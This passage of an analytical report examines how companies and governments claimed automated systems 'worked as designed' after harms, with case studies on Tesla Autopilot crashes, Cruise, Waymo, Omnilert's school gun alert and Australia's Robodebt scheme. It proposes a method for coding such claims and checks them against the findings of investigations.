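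Much of the gap, however, comes from how the editors used the tag. In 29% of the incidents with responses, nobody knew who the developer or deployer was, so the "responses" came from other people. Without those cases, the paper's rounded percentages imply about 16 incidents with responses among some 430 in which one organisation was both developer and deployer, and about 18 among some 440 others. The rates are then 3.7% and 4.1%, a difference of about two incidents. It seems safer to conclude that tagged responses are rare in both groups.

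### Half of incidents, if any comment counts

A looser definition of a response gives a much higher figure. *What Comes After Harm?* (Xiao, Zou and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,060 incidents from the AIAAIC Repository, using the summaries and the linked articles. In 541 of them (51%), it found some communication from the party responsible for the harm, such as an apology or explanation. GPT-4 Turbo did most of the coding, and on a sample of 200 incidents it matched human coders' decisions about actions 87% of the time.

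One study finds responses in 5% of incidents and the other in 51%. They use different databases, but that alone is unlikely to explain the gap. Xiao and colleagues count a comment quoted in a news story as a response, and this is the kind of response most companies give.

A conformance claim is one kind of communication from the responsible organisation, so such claims can appear in at most about half of these incidents, allowing for some coding errors. The true share is presumably well below that, since the 541 cases also include apologies, promises and other kinds of explanation. The model found no comment from the organisation in the remaining 49%, so a study of company statements alone leaves out about half of the recorded incidents.

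Recorded changes were less common than comments. Xiao and colleagues found a remedy in 25% of incidents and a reform in 20%. Compensation appeared in 6%, and in 4% an organisation discontinued a product or feature. Organisations may have made other changes without announcing them, so these percentages do not measure how many systems they repaired.

Companies say even less to their investors. US securities law requires listed companies to disclose risks that a reasonable investor would consider important, and they can be held liable for misstatements. Allmendinger and colleagues found 1,901 incidents involving companies that had filed such disclosures both before and after the incident. The company reported the incident in 33 of these cases, or 1.7%. In 845 cases, the company's filings mentioned that type of risk both before and after the incident. Companies left the wording unchanged in 45%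 of those 845 cases and made only general edits in another 44%.

This silence need not mean that the companies hid anything, since one misleading image in Google's search results, for example, is unlikely to affect the value of its parent company, Alphabet. But it leaves researchers very few securities filings in which to look for conformance claims. Such a claim would deserve more trust in a filing than in a press statement, because a false claim in a filing could lead to legal trouble.

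### An early study of the statements themselves

In a public relations study, Prahl and Goh (2021) compared 23 AI failures, the companies' statements about them, and the media coverage that followed. They found that several strategies from existing theories of crisis communication could work for AI failures, while others tended to be unsuccessful. They also noticed a newer strategy, in which a company takes advantage of uncertainty about who is accountable for an AI system.

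An organisation can use a conformance claim to exploit the same uncertainty. If the software did what it should and the operator followed the instructions, an outsider can't easily tell who should answer for the harm. Prahl and Goh studied 23 cases, enough to show that companies use such a strategy but not how often. They judged success partly by media coverage, which is a reasonable measure of a press office's work but weak evidence of whether anyone corrected the system. They also call the events the "inevitable malfunctions" of AI, a description that a company making a conformance claim would reject.

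### How to count conformance claims

To count responses properly, researchers would draw a random sample of incidents with a known developer or deployer and record what each organisation said, if anything. They would leave out cases such as anonymous deepfake scams, which have no organisation to respond. They would also record refusals to comment separately from cases where they found no comment, because finding none may only mean that the search was poor.

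They would then need the full text of each statement. A journalist may quote only a few words of a long explanation, and the first article about an incident often appears before the company has explained anything. They would also need later statements, because companies sometimes change their account.

Researchers need to write the coding rule before coding starts, and at least two coders should apply it independently. Allmendinger and colleagues set a good example. They wrote their codebook first and published it. They used one language model to code every incident and a second to code a tenth of them independently, and they compared the first model's work with a human coder's on 100 incidents. The first model and the human reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.92, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The two annotators who were given only the name of Popchanovska and colleagues'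 denial label reached 0.60. The tasks differ, so the comparison is rough, but a written definition would probably have helped.

A sample of 400 incidents would be enough for a useful estimate. If 20 of them contained a conformance claim, the estimate would be 5%, and the true rate would probably lie between about 3% and 8%. The AI Incident Database has about five reports per incident, so researchers would have to read some 2,000 articles and then search for the original statements. Two people could do that in a few months, or faster with a language model whose work they checked.

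Coders could classify each statement by whether it claims that the system worked as designed. The claim is *explicit* if the speaker says that the system behaved as designed or intended in this incident. It is *implied* if the speaker defends the system by pointing to a user, a setting, the conditions or the system's general record, without saying how it behaved. Otherwise it is *absent*. Coders would record apologies and fixes separately, because a company may defend its product and also repair it.

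Knightscope's report on its robot illustrates the rule. In the passage that the AI Incident Database reproduces, Knightscope cites the clean driving record and says that the robots typically moved at about one mile an hour and had met thousands of adults, children and pets. It also says that their sensors could detect their surroundings "from less than an inch away to over 300 feet".

| Question | Code | Reason |
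|---|---|---|
| Who is speaking? | Developer | Knightscope makes the robot, and a different organisation deployed it |
| Does the speaker admit the event? | Yes | The company issued an incident report and apologised |
| Does the speaker say the system behaved as designed in this incident? | No | The passage describes the robots in general, not this collision |
| Does the speaker defend the system in another way? | Yes | It cites a clean record and a wide sensing range |
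| Does the speaker name a specification? | In part | It gives the sensing range, but not what a robot should do when a child is close |
| Does the speaker describe a change to prevent a repeat? | Barely | The database's editors found few details about prevention |
| **Conformance claim** | **Implied** | |

A second coder could reasonably choose "absent", because a company may list its sensors just to describe its product. The passage also doesn't show what went wrong. If the sensors could detect objects less than an inch away, either they missed the boy, which would suggest a fault or limit in the sensing, or they detected him and the robot failed to avoid him.

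The rest of Knightscope's report might resolve this, because it includes the company's account of the collision. If Knightscope says there that the robot responded as programmed, the statement should be coded as explicit rather than implied. Borderline statements like this one are probably common, so a study should publish two rates, one for explicit claims alone and one for explicit and implied claims together.

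## Case reports: driving automation, where statements can be checked against investigations

Counting claims that a system worked as designed would show how common they are, but checking whether they are true requires records that become available later. Driving automation provides more of these records than other uses of AI do, because cars store data as they run and public bodies investigate crashes.

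In the United States, two federal agencies may examine the same crash. NHTSA can order a recall, so its investigators ask whether a vehicle has a defect. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) looks for the probable cause without assigning blame, and it can only make recommendations. Federal law keeps its reports out of lawsuits for damages.

Even so, outsiders depend on the company for data. The NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017), its report on the Williston crash, explains that the Tesla stored data on its steering, speed, pedals and automation on a removable memory card. No commercial tool could read the data, so the investigators relied on Tesla to retrieve and interpret it.

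The crashes with the fullest records are also famous. They can show how a claim turned out to be true, incomplete or misleading, but not how often companies make such claims or how often they hold up. For each case, it is still useful to ask which specification the speaker meant, whether the claim was true, what it left out, and what changed afterwards.

### Williston, Florida, May 2016

On 7 May 2016, Joshua Brown was travelling east on US-27A, a four-lane divided road, in a Tesla Model S. Autopilot was steering and holding the car at 74 mph, 9 mph over the limit. A lorry coming the other way turned left across his lanes. The car did not slow down and passed under the trailer, which sheared off its roof, and Brown died. The day was clear, and the NTSB calculated that the two drivers could have had up to 10.4 seconds to see and respond to each other.

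In a statement on 30 June, which Jalopnik's *The First Fatal Crash In A Self-Driving Car Has Happened* reproduces in full, Tesla said that neither Autopilot nor the driver had "noticed the white side of the tractor trailer against a brightly lit sky". It added that Autopilot told drivers to keep their hands on the wheel, and that this was the first known death in just over 130 million miles of Autopilot use, compared with one every 94 million miles for all US vehicles. This was an implied conformance claim, because Tesla defended the system by pointing to the conditions, the driver's duties and the general record, without saying that the car had behaved as designed.

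Later evidence gives little support to the idea that the car might have braked for a darker trailer or on a duller day, as the explanation about the sky suggests. NHTSA tested a Model S and a comparable Mercedes on a track, and neither responded effectively to a target crossing its path. Tesla's camera software recognised vehicles from a large collection of images of their rear ends, while its radar looked for vehicles moving in the same direction as the car. Automatic braking required both to agree. None of the dozen carmakers that NHTSA asked said it had designed its emergency braking systems, up to the 2016 models, to brake for crossing traffic.

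Tesla's statement therefore left out what other owners most needed to know, which was that they should not expect the car to brake for a vehicle crossing the road. BMW's manual included this warning for its own cruise control. NHTSA noted that Tesla's manual was less specific, with a short list of situations and a general warning that the features might fail for many other reasons.

NHTSA closed its investigation in January 2017 without identifying a defect or any incident in which the systems "did not perform as designed". It had also examined foreseeable misuse, because under US law an unreasonable risk from such misuse can be a defect. The agency ordered Tesla to explain what misuse the company had considered. Tesla's engineers had considered that drivers might stop paying attention or fall asleep. NHTSA called a distraction of more than seven seconds, as in Brown's case, "uncommon, but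 foreseeable". It concluded, however, that Tesla appeared to have dealt with the unreasonable risk.

The NTSB agreed about the braking. Its report, adopted that September, says that the system "was not designed to, and did not, identify the truck". But the NTSB examined the driver's supervision more closely. Autopilot was active for 37 minutes of Brown's 41-minute trip, and in that time the car detected his hands on the wheel for a total of 25 seconds. The longest period between alerts without his hands detected on the wheel was nearly six minutes. The car displayed seven visual warnings, six of which progressed to a chime. Each time, Brown responded before the next chime and Autopilot stayed on. The monitoring system had also worked as designed, since a driver could restart the sequence of warnings repeatedly by touching the wheel.

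It is harder to say whether the road was within Autopilot's operating conditions, because Tesla had described those conditions in several ways. In one passage of the owner's manual, Tesla wrote that the steering feature was for roads "where access is limited by entry and exit ramps", which excludes US-27A because it has side roads and driveways. Tesla told NHTSA that the feature was designed for highways with a centre divider and clear lane markings, and US-27A fits that description. The car's software classed the road as "preferred" and would have allowed up to 90 mph on it.

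The NTSB relied on the manual and concluded that Brown could use Autopilot on roads Tesla had not intended it for. Board member Christopher Hart agreed with the report, but added that US-27A is arguably a highway and that very few owners read the manual. Earlier in the trip, Brown had also used Autopilot on an undivided two-lane road, which even the software classed as "non-preferred".

Both agencies' findings can be true because they answer different questions. NHTSA's sentence about performance compares what the car did with what Tesla had designed it to do. The NTSB asked why the crash happened. It found that the probable cause was the lorry driver's failure to yield, combined with Brown's inattention due to overreliance on automation, and that Autopilot's design had contributed by letting him disengage from driving for so long. According to Jalopnik's *Two Years On, A Father Is Still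 Fighting Tesla Over Autopilot*, the NTSB's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, accepted that "Tesla's system worked as designed" but said it gave the driver "far too much leeway". Brad Templeton made a similar distinction in *NHTSA ODI report exonerates Tesla in fatal crash*, writing that a car can tempt drivers to trust it too much without being legally defective.

NHTSA and the NTSB still disagreed about inattentive drivers. NHTSA thought that Tesla had adequately addressed the risk, while the NTSB found that checking for hands on the wheel was not an effective way to keep drivers engaged. NHTSA later moved towards the NTSB's view. After a much larger investigation and a recall of all Tesla vehicles with Autopilot, it concluded that the system's controls and warnings had been insufficient in certain circumstances. By then, Teslas using Autopilot had hit other crossing lorries. In *Benavides v. Tesla*,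 a jury later held the company partly responsible for another Florida crash.

A carmaker could have accepted all of the NTSB's recommendations after the Williston crash while maintaining that nothing had malfunctioned. The NTSB recommended that Tesla and five other carmakers restrict their automation to the conditions they had designed it for, and find better ways to sense whether drivers were paying attention. It asked NHTSA to develop a method for verifying the restrictions, and to require companies to report crashes and the miles driven with automation switched on. It also wanted a standard set of crash data that investigators could read.

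Tesla changed the software in September 2016, before either agency reported. The new version shortened the time drivers could keep their hands off the wheel and locked them out of the steering feature after three warnings. According to BuzzFeed News' *Tesla Cleared In Fatal Autopilot Crash Investigation*, Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, said the update would have prevented Brown's death. In Fortune's (2017) account, he said it would "likely" have done so.

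The crash data suggest that Musk may have been right, but because of the new software's lockout rather than because it warned drivers sooner. Brown last used the controls 1 minute 51 seconds before the impact, and on an open road the new software waited two minutes before its first warning. But he had already received seven warnings on that trip, so the lockout would probably have switched off the steering feature. This design change might therefore have saved him, even though nothing in the car had broken.

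### How the finding travelled

Despite NHTSA's caveat that closing the case did not rule out a defect, BuzzFeed News used "cleared" in its headline, and Popular Science's *Tesla's fatal crash can't be blamed on software errors* incorrectly said the report had concluded that any defect was "with the human driver". On the day NHTSA released the report, an agency spokesman told reporters that manufacturers should design "with the inattentive driver in mind".

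A statistic from the same report was repeated even more widely. NHTSA had calculated that airbag-deployment crashes per mile fell by almost 40% after Tesla installed the steering feature. The calculation covered all miles driven before and after installation, whether or not the driver was using Autopilot, so it could not isolate Autopilot's effect.

In 2018, after Walter Huang died in a Model X that had been using Autopilot, Tesla said NHTSA had found that an early version "resulted in 40% fewer crashes". Fortune's *Tesla Blames Driver in Latest Fatal Model X Crash* (2018) printed the statement, which also argued that liability depends on a broken promise and that "there was none here". Tesla was using a regulator's limited calculation to defend itself over a different crash. Carrier Management (2018) reported that neither Tesla nor NHTSA had released the underlying data, so outsiders could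 not check the figure.

### Handan, China, January 2016

Gao Yaning, 23, died less than four months before Brown. The Model S he was driving ran into the back of a road sweeper near Handan in northern China. Police held him mainly responsible. His father, Gao Jubin, sued Tesla that July, accusing the company and its sales staff of exaggerating what Autopilot could do.

Tesla first said publicly that it had "no way of knowing" whether Autopilot had been on, because the damage had left the car "physically incapable of transmitting log data to our servers". Reuters reported the statement, and Fortune's *Tesla Says It Is Investigating a Fatal Crash in China* (2016) carried it. In 2018 a spokesperson told Jalopnik that an outside appraisal of the car's data was incomplete, but that Tesla had no reason to believe Autopilot had "ever functioned other than as designed".

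That wording leaves open whether Autopilot was on. If it was off, the claim is true but irrelevant to the crash. The claim could still be true if Autopilot was on, because Tesla's manual warned that its cruise control might not brake for a stationary vehicle, especially above 50 mph and when a car ahead moved out of the way. The dashboard video shows a similar situation, in which a car ahead changes lanes, leaving the sweeper in Gao's path, and the Tesla does not slow down.

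Autopilot was probably on during the fatal 2016 crash in China. The family's lawyer, Cathrine Guo, told Jalopnik that Tesla had handed over a document decoding the car's memory card, which showed Autopilot in use. Some news reports claimed more. CGTN's *Two years on, Tesla admits autopilot mode behind death of Chinese driver* attributes the reported admission to a lawyer working on the case. Yicai Global's *Tesla Admits Autopilot Feature Led to Fatal China Crash in 2016* notes that the original report did not identify which side the lawyer represented, but it presents an admission that Autopilot was on as an admission that Autopilot was responsible. According to Gasgoo, Tesla called the investigation report incomplete and said it would cooperate with the court.

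The memory card also casts doubt on the 2016 statement. According to the NTSB, data that a Model S has not uploaded remain in the car, and investigators can recover them from the card, so the evidence could have survived the failed transmission. Tesla may not have had access to the card, since it complained that the family had given it no additional information, but it would have been more accurate to say that it had "no way of knowing yet".

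The family and Tesla also relied on different specifications for Autopilot. According to Gao Jubin, a salesperson had told his son that he could sleep on the highway while Autopilot drove. Tesla relied on the manual, and said the father had described his son as reading it "over and over again". After the lawsuit began, Tesla replaced a Chinese term meaning "self-driving" on its website with one for driver assistance. The change brought the website closer to the manual, but it could not show what the salesperson had said.

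The Handan crash also affects the safety record that Tesla cited after Williston. If Autopilot was on in both crashes, there had been two deaths in about 130 million miles, or one per 65 million, which is worse than the US average that Tesla chose for comparison. Neither rate is reliable, because each is based on too few deaths. With one death in 130 million miles, a standard 95% interval runs from about one death per 23 million miles to one per 5 billion, so Tesla's figures could not show whether Autopilot was safer or more dangerous than ordinary driving.

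### Cruise in San Francisco, October 2023

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman crossing the street and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The car braked, hit her and stopped. Then it tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet underneath it.

In its first public account, Cruise described the other driver's collision and said its own car had braked aggressively to minimise the impact. It did not mention the dragging. Senior managers knew about the dragging by the next morning, but the company did not correct the account.

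Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to review its conduct and published the findings in January 2024. The review found that staff who met officials the day after the crash had known about the dragging but had not pointed it out. They had relied on the video to show it, but a poor internet connection probably kept some officials from seeing the video clearly. Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership, bad judgement and an adversarial attitude towards regulators, but did not find that employees had set out to deceive them.

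A technical review by the engineering firm Exponent, carried out alongside the legal one, found that the car had wrongly classified the collision as a side impact. Cruise had designed its cars to pull out of traffic after some collisions, so the software applied an intended response to a situation it had misread, much as the Mars Polar Lander had done. A spokesperson could have said that pulling over was designed behaviour, and an engineer could have replied that the detection system had malfunctioned. Cruise's actual statement avoided the issue by leaving out everything from the point where the car moved again.

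California suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars later that month. In November, the company recalled the software in 950 vehicles so that they would remain stopped after a similar crash. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

Comparing Cruise's statement with the video shows that the statement left out the most serious part of the event, but does not explain why. Quinn Emanuel needed internal messages and interviews to examine the motive. After that review, in November 2024, Cruise admitted in an agreement with federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation, and agreed to pay $500,000. No comparable public record shows what Tesla's staff knew when they drafted the Williston and Handan statements, so it would be unfair to infer an intention to mislead from the omissions alone.

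### Waymo in the San Francisco blackout, December 2025

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, used the language of design more helpfully after a power cut. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco. Some of Waymo's cars stopped at junctions where the traffic lights had gone out, and others stopped in the middle of those junctions. The company suspended its service that evening and resumed it the next afternoon.

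Fortune reported that Waymo first said its cars were designed to treat dead signals as four-way stops, but that the size of the outage had created unusual conditions. If Waymo had said nothing more, the public would have had the specification and an excuse, but not the reason the cars had blocked the road.

On 23 December Waymo published *Autonomously navigating the real world*, which repeated the claim about four-way stops and then explained what had gone wrong. When a car's software is uncertain at a dark signal, it may request confirmation before the car proceeds. Waymo said its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the day of the outage, but that so many had requested confirmation at once that a backlog formed, and the resulting delays contributed to congestion.

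A small excess of requests is enough to cause this. Suppose remote staff can answer 100 requests an hour and 120 arrive. After three hours, 60 cars are waiting, and the last in the queue will wait 36 minutes. If those cars are standing in traffic lanes, they may block other cars, including those whose requests staff have already answered. The fleet has jammed even though every car followed its instructions, because nobody matched staffing to the number of requests.

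Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University, had reached a similar view before Waymo published its account. He told Fortune that the problem looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a failure of the cars' software, and that Waymo should have suspended service sooner. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, had also listed a poor system for managing requests among the possible causes, along with a loss of wireless communications and cars rejecting advice from staff.

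Waymo also identified an outdated specification, saying it had introduced the confirmation checks out of caution during its early deployment and was now adapting them to its current scale. It announced software that would tell cars about regional outages so that they could cross "more decisively", along with revised emergency plans and further training for first responders. Cars that request confirmation less often give people fewer chances to catch mistakes, so Waymo would have to test whether the cars make good decisions without the extra check.

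Waymo did not say how many cars got stuck or how long they waited, and the 7,000 successful crossings mean little without the number of failed or delayed ones. Smith wants companies to explain what happened and why (including what they don't yet know), what they will do about it, and when and how they have done it. Waymo covered much of the first and some of the second, but on the third it said only that the changes were under way. Unlike Tesla's remark about Handan, Waymo's post still gave outsiders a cause they could question and changes they could later check.

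### Santa Monica, January 2026

A month later, Waymo defended a car's performance by comparing it with a human driver. At about 8:30 a.m. on 23 January 2026, one of its cars, with nobody inside, hit a nine-year-old girl near a primary school in Santa Monica, California. She had got out of a car in a queue and run into the road from behind a stopped SUV. She reported minor injuries and did not need an ambulance.

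Waymo said that its car had detected the child and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School* reports that the company also said its "peer-reviewed model" showed that a fully attentive human would have hit her at about 14 mph. If both figures are right, the car's braking made a large difference, because energy rises with the square of speed and a car has more than five times as much at 14 mph as at 6 mph.

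This claim is more informative than "the system worked as designed", because outsiders can examine the standard it uses. But peer reviewers who assess the model's method do not verify the measurements that Waymo fed into it for this crash. The model also takes the approach speed as given, because it compares how a car and a person would react "in this same situation".

A rough calculation shows that slowing down beside a school queue can matter more than reacting quickly. If both drivers brake hard at 0.8 g, or about 7.8 metres per second squared, slowing from 17 to 6 mph takes about 3.2 metres and slowing from 17 to 14 mph takes about 1.2 metres. The imagined human therefore starts braking two metres later, which at 17 mph is a delay of about 0.27 seconds. But if that same human had been doing 10 mph at the same spot when the child appeared, the car would have stopped before reaching her.

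Waymo's car was well below the 25 mph limit at that point, and many people would have driven faster. Billy Riggs, a professor at the University of San Francisco, told KQED that Waymo's cars follow the speed limit, unlike many humans in school zones, and that a faster collision would have been much more severe. He also criticised the company's recent record on sharing data. The comparison with an attentive human does not show whether 17 mph was a sensible speed there, which is a question of validation.

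The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a preliminary account released on 3 March, confirms some of Waymo's version. Based on video from the car and a school security camera, it says the car was travelling at 17 mph, braked, hit the child and stopped almost immediately. It places the collision about 40 feet beyond the end of a 15 mph zone, a distance a car covers in 1.6 seconds at 17 mph. It does not give the speed at impact, so the figure of under 6 mph is Waymo's own, as is the 14 mph estimate.

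The NTSB had not determined a probable cause when it released those facts. NHTSA had opened its own preliminary evaluation on 28 January. The NTSB had also begun investigating how Waymo's cars behaved around school buses in Austin, Texas. In Santa Monica, NTSB investigators could use the video to check the impact speed and find how fast the car was going before it left the 15 mph zone.

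## Case reports: automated decisions and detection in schools, courts, hospitals and welfare

When a car crashes with its automation switched on, a federal agency may send investigators. Nobody has that job when a risk score misleads a judge or a hospital's software misses a sick patient. Richards and colleagues point out that most incidents in the AI Incident Database have no public investigation report. The records of the four cases below came from separate, ad hoc efforts. A state inspector general acted on complaints about a school system. A new Australian government set up a Royal Commission into a programme that the previous government had run. Reporters asked a Florida sheriff's office for its data, and doctors in Michigan studied their own hospital's patients.

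The people affected also had less choice than most drivers, such as Joshua Brown, who switched Autopilot on himself. A pupil cannot opt out of the school's cameras. Richards and colleagues have a category for people harmed in civic processes they cannot avoid, such as applying to the government or visiting a hospital. Some people harmed on the road had no choice either, including the woman dragged by Cruise's driverless car. A company can hardly defend itself by accusing people of misusing a product they never used, so the blame tends to fall on whoever stood between the software and the person it harmed, such as a head teacher or a hospital's technical staff.

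### Kenwood High School, October 2025

On Monday 20 October 2025, 16-year-old Taki Allen was eating crisps outside Kenwood High School while he and his friends waited for a lift home from football practice. Omnilert's software flagged him on a school camera, the company's monitoring staff looked at the image, and at 7:04 p.m. Omnilert sent the school district an alert. Blake Mitchell, a company spokesman, told The Baltimore Banner that the team verified the image and passed it on because it "closely resembled a gun being held".

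District staff correctly judged that the picture showed no gun. According to the timeline in Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025), two district safety officials and a county police representative reviewed the alert and had cancelled it by 7:06. The school's principal, Kate Smith, did not notice the cancellation, and at 7:17 she reported the alert to the school resource officer, a police officer assigned to the school. Because it was after hours, that officer called the local precinct. The first police officer arrived at 7:23.

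Allen and three friends later sued. *School's AI Surveillance System Flagged Student's Bag of Doritos as a Gun* (Simpson, 2026) summarises their complaint, which says that eight officers ran towards the boys, several with guns drawn, and handcuffed and searched all four. The officers found no weapon, and one of them remarked, "It's the Omnilert."

Omnilert said afterwards that "the process functioned as intended", and the district made a similar claim about the technology. This is true if the process ends when the software sends a picture to a person, or when the district finishes its review. The review was also fast, reaching the correct decision two minutes after the alert. But the process failed by the district's own description, which says that after a cancellation "no further law enforcement or safety action is taken". Eleven minutes after this cancellation, the principal called a police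 officer.

Omnilert could fairly blame its customer for only part of the failure. Maryland's inspector general for education, who published a report on the incident that November, found that Smith had opened the alert from a text message, paused the video and enlarged the image. According to the report, as quoted in The Baltimore Banner, someone viewing the alert on a phone this way "could overlook" the cancellation. Smith noticed it only after the police told her they had cleared the grounds. Staff receive both alerts and cancellations as Omnilert notifications, so part of the failure involved the company's product, even if that product is narrowly defined.

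The district's account of its protocol also changed. Its spokesperson first said that Smith had followed protocol by telling the resource officer. Three days after the incident, the spokesperson said that administrators are expected to deal with the central security staff directly, and the following week the district said that principals receive alerts only "for awareness purposes". This may have been the rule all along, but the inspector general could not confirm that the district had trained its principals before switching the system on, because investigators received no attendance logs. Many parents would want a principal who sees what looks like a gun to call the officer assigned to her school. Smith did make a mistake, but she also resembles the operators in Elish's moral crumple zone.

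The inspector general reported that the software had shown no bias, because it detects objects and does not take a person's race into account. Allen is Black, and his grandfather, Lamont Davis, asked whether the principal would have alerted anyone if the boys had been white. The finding about the software does not answer his question, which is about the principal's decision.

The cause of the alert is uncertain. Mitchell attributed it to the lighting, the colouring of the bag and the way Allen held it. The inspector general's report emphasised the position and angle of Allen's hand and said that the system "did not detect a single blue potato chip bag as a threat". Allen told The Banner that police had shown him the picture and that it looked like a bag of crisps.

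#### What the alert figures show

The inspector general also published figures that help show whether the specification was good. Matthews (2026), in *What is Omnilalert?*, reports that Omnilert's monitors filtered out 96% of the objects the software flagged, and that fewer than 1% of the alerts that reached the district over two years required a call to the police. So for every 10,000 objects flagged, about 400 reached the district and fewer than four required a call to the police. This is roughly the rate to expect from any detector that looks for something as rare as a gun in a school.

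The students' lawsuit describes these figures as a false positive rate of more than 99%. Matthews objects that this goes too far, since some alerts involved replica weapons or things that deserved a closer look. The distinction matters little for the design of the process, because almost no unreviewed alerts call for police either way. The Kenwood alert went to 15 people, ten of them in the police department.

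Charles County, also in Maryland, bought the same product but sends alerts only to its security team. "Principals are not security experts," its director of school safety, Jason Stoddard, told The Banner. He said his district had no false positives, though he also described alerts about children who turned out to have toy weapons. His arrangement would probably have prevented the Kenwood search without any change to the software, because the principal would not have received the cancelled alert and so could not have passed it on. The drawback is that a principal may also be the person best placed to recognise a pupil or lock a door.

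Baltimore County's school district changed its procedures without retracting its defence of the system. It retrained administrators and its police partners in November, reminded resource officers what to do after hours, and said it would adopt the inspector general's recommendations. These were to reconsider how many people receive alerts, to view alerts in Omnilert's app instead of in text messages, and to train staff twice a year. The district also said that the inspector general's report "affirms the information we provided". The recommendations that The Banner lists are all for the district, and none is for Omnilert to make a cancellation harder to miss.

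The students filed their lawsuit on 17 November 2026. According to the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law's *Omnilert*, they seek damages and an order barring the county and its schools from using such systems until they have adequate procedures for verifying alerts, communicating cancellations and training staff. Nobody has yet proved the allegations in court. Most of what the order would require concerns how staff handle and communicate alerts, so Omnilert could show that its detector met every target without answering the students' main complaint.

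Some critics took the company's statement as an admission that the police response was part of the plan. *Handcuffed for Eating Doritos* (Branch, 2025) argues that if "pointing guns at a child with a snack is success," people must question such systems. This is a little unfair to Omnilert, which never said that the police response was planned. But the evening ended with a boy in handcuffs, and the company invited that reading by using a word as broad as "process" to describe what happened.

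Omnilert's software missed a gunman's weapon at Antioch High School. According to SecurityInfoWatch's *Legal Brief*, the company said the gunman had not been close enough to the cameras for an accurate reading. A survivor's lawsuit alleges, among other things, that Omnilert failed to warn of the system's known limitations. If the detector works only within a certain distance, a school needs to know that distance when deciding where to put the cameras.

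### Robodebt

Robodebt, an Australian scheme for recovering welfare overpayments, used arithmetic that anyone can check by hand rather than machine learning. This makes it an unusually clear example of how a minister could describe a system as working while it demanded money from people who owed none.

The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) describes how the Department of Human Services checked the wages that people on benefits had reported. The department took a person's wages for the year from tax records, averaged them over the year's 26 fortnights, and compared the average with what the person had reported for each fortnight on benefits. If the average was higher, the department invited the person to show that they had not under-reported. If they did not show this, it demanded repayment.

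Suppose, to keep the numbers simple, that a person's benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above $100 in a fortnight. Mia earns $2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights and then loses her job. She claims benefits for the other 13 fortnights and truthfully reports that she earned nothing. Her tax record shows $26,000 for the year, an average of $1,000 a fortnight. The system therefore calculates that she had $1,000 in unreported income in each fortnight on benefits and was overpaid $450 each time. Over 13 fortnights, this adds up to a debt of $5,850 that she does not owe.

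Tom earns $1,000 every fortnight of the year, claims benefits for 13 of those fortnights, and falsely reports no wages. His tax record shows $26,000, the same as Mia's, but he really does owe $5,850. Because their yearly totals are identical, code that only divides the total cannot distinguish Tom from Mia, however carefully it is written. Peter Whiteford, who studied averaging for the Royal Commission, wrote in Austaxpolicy that the method was especially likely to be wrong for students, because the academic year and the tax year do not coincide.

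By January 2017 the system had produced about 170,000 notices in roughly six months, and many recipients said they did not owe the money. Alan Tudge, the minister for human services, refused to scrap it. The New Daily's *Centrelink saga* (2017) quotes him as saying in an interview, "The system is working." He accepted that about 20% of people could explain the mismatch between their records, but rejected the opposition's claim that this was an error rate. "That is absolutely false, this is the system working as intended," he said, according to SBS's *Centrelink system is working*.

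Tudge's answer would make sense if notices were only requests for an explanation, since a tax inspector who queries 100 returns and accepts 20 explanations has not made 20 mistakes. But people who did not answer, or could no longer find payslips from as far back as 2010, could receive a bill calculated from the average. On Tudge's reading, it is also hard to think of an outcome that would have counted against the system, because an explained mismatch showed that the checking had worked and an unexplained one meant that the person owed the money.

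The public also heard little about how the system calculated debts. Christian Porter, who filled in while Tudge was on leave, later testified that the talking points he received for interviews avoided the question of whether the scheme used averaging (The New Daily, *Minister at height of Robodebt scandal gives evidence*, 2023).

#### How a false assurance survived an official check

The department paused the system in January 2017 to deal with problems in its rollout. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, an independent official who investigates government agencies, was examining it at the time. This was formally an outside check of a kind that most automated decisions never get. In April the Ombudsman concluded that the system complied with law and policy, and the system then resumed.

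However, the Ombudsman was working from a misleading account. The Department of Social Services had held legal advice since 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with social security law. In 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission found that Serena Wilson, a senior official, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman's investigation. It also found that Mark Withnell of the Department of Human Services had intentionally misled Social Services officials in 2015, while they were preparing the proposal for Cabinet. It concluded that four other people the Royal Commission had referred to it had not acted corruptly.

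In September 2019 the government's Solicitor-General advised that aspects of averaging did not comply with the legislation. The government later stopped raising debts from averages alone, cancelled the existing ones and promised to repay what it had wrongly collected.

The Royal Commission reported in July 2023 that the scheme was flawed from the outset. Averaging did not follow the method of calculating income that the Social Security Act required, its results were often inaccurate, and the scheme's demands caused people suffering. The Act was also a specification, and the department had no power to change it. Tudge's statement may have been true of the software, which divided by 26 as instructed, but it was wrong about the system that Parliament had authorised.

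The Commission also found that Tudge, in defending the scheme as minister, had used information about welfare recipients in the media to discourage criticism, which it called an abuse of power. It said this had the effect of "inhibiting open dialogue and analysis of the flaws of the Scheme", in a passage the blog North Coast Voices reproduces. The Commission wrote that a later minister, Stuart Robert, also defending the scheme, had cited "statistics which he knew could not be right", a passage Shorten reads aloud in *Transcript by The Hon Bill Shorten MP*.

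Robodebt is one of the few cases in which an official inquiry has found that publicly defending an automated system made it harder to find the system's faults. The finding concerns Tudge's whole media strategy, not his remark that the system was working as intended. Officials probably did more to keep the scheme going by withholding legal advice from the Ombudsman than ministers did through interviews.

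The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme's *Report* (2023) recommends that agencies that automate decisions explain the process in plain language, offer a clear route to a review, and release their business rules and algorithms to independent experts. An economist who had seen the averaging rule in 2016 could have found the problem in Mia's case in an afternoon.

### COMPAS and the two meanings of a fair score

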